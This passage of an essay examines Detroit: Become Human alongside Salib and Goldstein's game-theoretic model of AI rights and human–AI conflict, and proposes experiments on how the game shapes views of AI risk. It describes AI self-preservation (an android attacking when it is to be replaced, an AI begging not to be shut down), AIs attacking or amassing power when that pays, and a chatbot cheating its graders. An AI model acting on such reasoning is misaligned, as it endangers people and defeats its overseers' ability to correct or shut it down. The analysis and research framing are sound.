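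Someone who cares about Kara might suggest protecting AIs from the worst treatment, for instance by making it illegal to delete or reprogram them at will. In the model, humans can still exploit AIs under such a law by making them work mostly for human purposes. If the AIs obey, they get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so both sides prefer this arrangement and the law produces peace.

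This peace lasts only as long as humans keep exploiting AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000 by behaving well. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans would therefore become less safe as they grew more altruistic.

The arrangement also depends heavily on the numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AIs still need more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which leaves the humans with less than 2,999. The humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so no version of the law works. AIs might not trust it anyway, because the more generous the protection, the more humans give up by keeping their word. Salib and Goldstein conclude that basic protections wouldn't reliably prevent conflict and "could make things worse".

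They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, an AI might trade a cure for a cancer for computing power. Each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, so both gain. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it, but many ordinary deals would give both sides something to lose. Over time, the gains from trade could far exceed anything either side could seize by force.

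An AI with property rights could use its money to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from humans or gain from trading with them. Peace would then break down, leaving humans worse off than if the fight had come earlier. They suggest that the law should stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it uses its wealth to become more able to harm people. Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, because neither side wants to be the only one unprepared.

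Salib and Goldstein's model is the most detailed case for thinking that machine rights and human safety go together, but it leaves little role for sympathetic stories. They recommend that even people who care mainly about AI welfare play down consciousness when they argue for rights. They note that humans have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. A player moved by Kara would most naturally want to stop people from hurting her or switching her off, but Salib and Goldstein expect such protections to do little for safety. Their view here is close to that of Bengio and Elmoznino, who worry that a right to survive would put people in danger.

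There may be better opportunities outside the law. *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on AI welfare, argues that many of the best ways to protect humans also protect AI systems, and vice versa, so we don't have to choose between them. It acknowledges real tensions between the two goals but warns that focusing only on those tensions could be self-fulfilling. The philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims also recommend looking for measures that serve both aims. One candidate is research into the inner workings of AI systems, which might help developers detect both hidden goals and signs of distress.

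Other safety measures, such as deceiving a model to test it or changing its goals without its consent, would be harder to reconcile with the model's interests. Saad and a colleague, Adam Bradley, have argued that it would be extremely difficult to align an apparently conscious AI (to make its goals fit ours) while also treating it ethically. Someone who has learned from *Detroit* to see things from the android's side might welcome research into how models work but object to reprogramming them, so the game could help some safety work and hinder other work.

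### Danger in *Detroit*

Much of *Detroit*'s plot deals with the dangers of AI, though some people say the game ignores them. Schubert describes a city where androids have replaced humans in many occupations and many people hate them for it. A single company dominates android production. An armed uprising can succeed, and if Markus uses the dirty bomb, the ending is sombre. The government also sends androids to camps.

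Much of this resembles the standoff that Salib and Goldstein describe. The androids are property, and no court will hear their complaints. Daniel attacks when he learns that his owners mean to replace him, which is when an AI in Salib and Goldstein's model would have most reason to act. A player who thought about Daniel's case could learn that a real AI system with goals may resist being replaced. But the game presents Daniel as heartbroken because he thought he was part of the family. In the model, a machine with no feelings would have the same reason to fight.

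*Detroit* also reaches peace by a different route. Markus's peaceful protest succeeds only if public opinion is high enough, and he raises it by holding back when the police attack. The humans give way out of sympathy for the androids, and nobody works out what the two sides could offer each other. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, a settlement that rests on goodwill alone would be fragile. The player never finds out whether this one lasts because, as Schubert notes, the story ends before the new arrangement can run into complications.

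*Detroit* probably comes closest to what risk researchers worry about when the player keeps Connor obedient, so that he keeps working for CyberLife to stop the uprising. In one version of the final battle, he can reach Markus only by killing Hank, the human detective who has been his partner. Connor hasn't woken up and has nothing against Hank, but kills him because he is in the way of the assignment.

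Even so, CyberLife wants the uprising stopped, and Connor is doing what it built him to do. The scene is therefore more about a company using a powerful machine against people who get in its way than about the problem Christiano described. Such use of a machine is also a serious danger, and players who only choose the kind options will miss it. Schubert interprets the scene as a comment on personhood. A player willing to shoot Markus because he isn't human must first shoot a human, and may start to wonder how different the two are.

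The game contains plenty of danger, but players may not connect it with real AI. Manderson suggests that the violent endings could reinforce existing fears of an android rebellion. Someone with that fear might not see the danger in a chatbot that quietly learned to cheat its graders, because it wouldn't resemble an angry robot.

### Androids as oppressed people

Other readers think it is a mistake to look for lessons about AI in *Detroit*, because the game is really about people. During Markus's march, the player can choose slogans such as "Equal Rights!", "No More Slavery!" and "We Have a Dream". A woman called Rose can help Kara and Alice escape to Canada, as the Underground Railroad helped people flee slavery. Markus's choice between peaceful and armed resistance recalls the common contrast between Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. Schubert adds that the real Detroit had a civil rights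 march in 1963 and a riot in 1967.

Before the game's release, David Cage said his story was about androids who wanted to be free, and that others could see parallels if they liked. But in a 2019 interview quoted by Bubnowska, he said the studio had wanted to talk about "our society", including segregation, discrimination and domestic violence. Bubnowska thinks the androids stand for human victims whom players already know about from outside the game.

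Isabella Hermann argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that science fiction writers make AI humanlike because drama for a human audience needs it. She thinks fictional AI works better as a metaphor for the human condition and social problems than as a literal picture of the technology. In her view, people who take it literally get a distorted idea of AI and lose sight of its real risks, such as surveillance and discrimination by governments and companies. She therefore expects these stories to distract only the people who read them literally.

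If most players do see the metaphor, *Detroit* may not affect their views on AI. Someone who finishes it thinking about racism has learned something about people but has no reason to think differently about a chatbot. Li and van Berlo's experiment on empathy for abused women relied on players applying the story to people in this way.

Bubnowska gives another reason to doubt that the game changes players' beliefs much. Its design rewards sympathy for some victims and not others. Androids in a sex club suffer abuse, but Bubnowska thinks players will hardly notice the sexism because nothing in the game draws attention to it. If players' sympathy for androids doesn't even extend to the treatment of women in the same scene, it seems unlikely to extend to software on their phones. This is a critic's interpretation, which Bubnowska didn't check by surveying players.

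The lesson about people may not be very good either. Schubert objects that all the racism in this future city is directed at androids, and that nobody discusses the fact that Markus looks like a Black man. The androids mostly do as Markus says, whereas the real civil rights movement depended on many people over a long time.

The main problem with treating *Detroit* purely as a metaphor is that the game repeatedly prompts players to think about actual machines. At the start, Chloe tells the player, "Don't forget: this is not just a story. This is our future." In a questionnaire, she asks whether they would leave their children with an android. Schubert thinks the revelation that Alice is an android is meant to make players ask whether they should care about her any less. It would not raise that question if androids were only stand-ins for people.

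The metaphor could also affect how players react to warnings about AI. In the game's version of the civil rights struggle, people who fear androids take the place of people who feared racial equality. A player who accepts the comparison might mistake a warning about AI for the same kind of prejudice. Black Americans had minds and interests like anyone else's, and people who denied it were wrong. The comparison assumes the same is true of AI systems, but whether they have minds is an open question, and a capable system could be dangerous either way.

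This crowding out would be unusual because it could affect players who are sure that the game isn't about AI. They might learn to distrust people who fear machines without ever wondering whether machines can feel. This is only a possibility, since nobody seems to have asked *Detroit* players what they think of people who warn about AI.

### What would crowding out look like?

Critics often make a similar complaint about warnings that AI could cause human extinction, saying that they distract from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, over two hundred times as many as took part in the Edge Hill experiment with *Detroit*. Participants read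 news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In general, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The distraction that critics feared didn't happen, at least for these two concerns.

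The result offers some hope that people can care about machines and worry about them at the same time. However, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about one danger displaces concern about another. Two fears about AI seldom conflict, since both are reasons to be wary of it. Someone who fears that AI could wipe out humanity can easily believe that it also discriminates. But sympathy for machines can be a reason against a safety measure, such as switching a system off.

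Headlines are also very different from *Detroit*. They take seconds to read and are presented as fact, while the game takes many hours, is openly fictional and gives the player someone to care about. The game could influence people more because they spend so long with it, or less because they know it is made up, and an experiment with headlines can't show which.

The choice of question matters too. If researchers ask people to rate each concern on a scale, people can give every concern the top score. But public attention and government money are limited, so a concern can get less of both even when nobody thinks it has become less serious. Suppose researchers instead ask people to divide 100 points among the problems that AI might cause, and people who haven't played *Detroit* give 10 points to the welfare of AIs, 30 to loss of human control and 60 to everything else. If players give 20 to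 welfare, they have 10 fewer points for the other concerns.

The extra 10 points have to come from other concerns, so what matters is which concerns lose them. If players still gave 30 points to loss of control, the game would have taken points only from other concerns, such as job losses. If they gave it only 20, the game would have made loss of control a lower priority, even if players still rated it as serious as everyone else did.

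Neither kind of question would show whether players had learned to look for the wrong danger. To test this, researchers could describe two systems, one that says it is suffering and wants to be free, and one that shows no emotion but has learned to cheat on its tests. They could then ask which is more likely to escape human control. If players chose the one that says it is suffering more often than other people did, *Detroit* would have changed their idea of what a dangerous AI looks like, even if it hadn't changed how much they worried about AI overall.

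Bengio and Elmoznino's fear is about what people would do, so researchers testing it need to ask about actions. They could describe an AI that had deceived its developers and was begging them not to switch it off, then ask what the developers should do. A player could think this AI was as dangerous as other people did and still be less willing to shut it down. The Corion experiments found that a description could make people more considerate towards AIs without making AIs seem less harmful, but they didn't include a question about switching one off.
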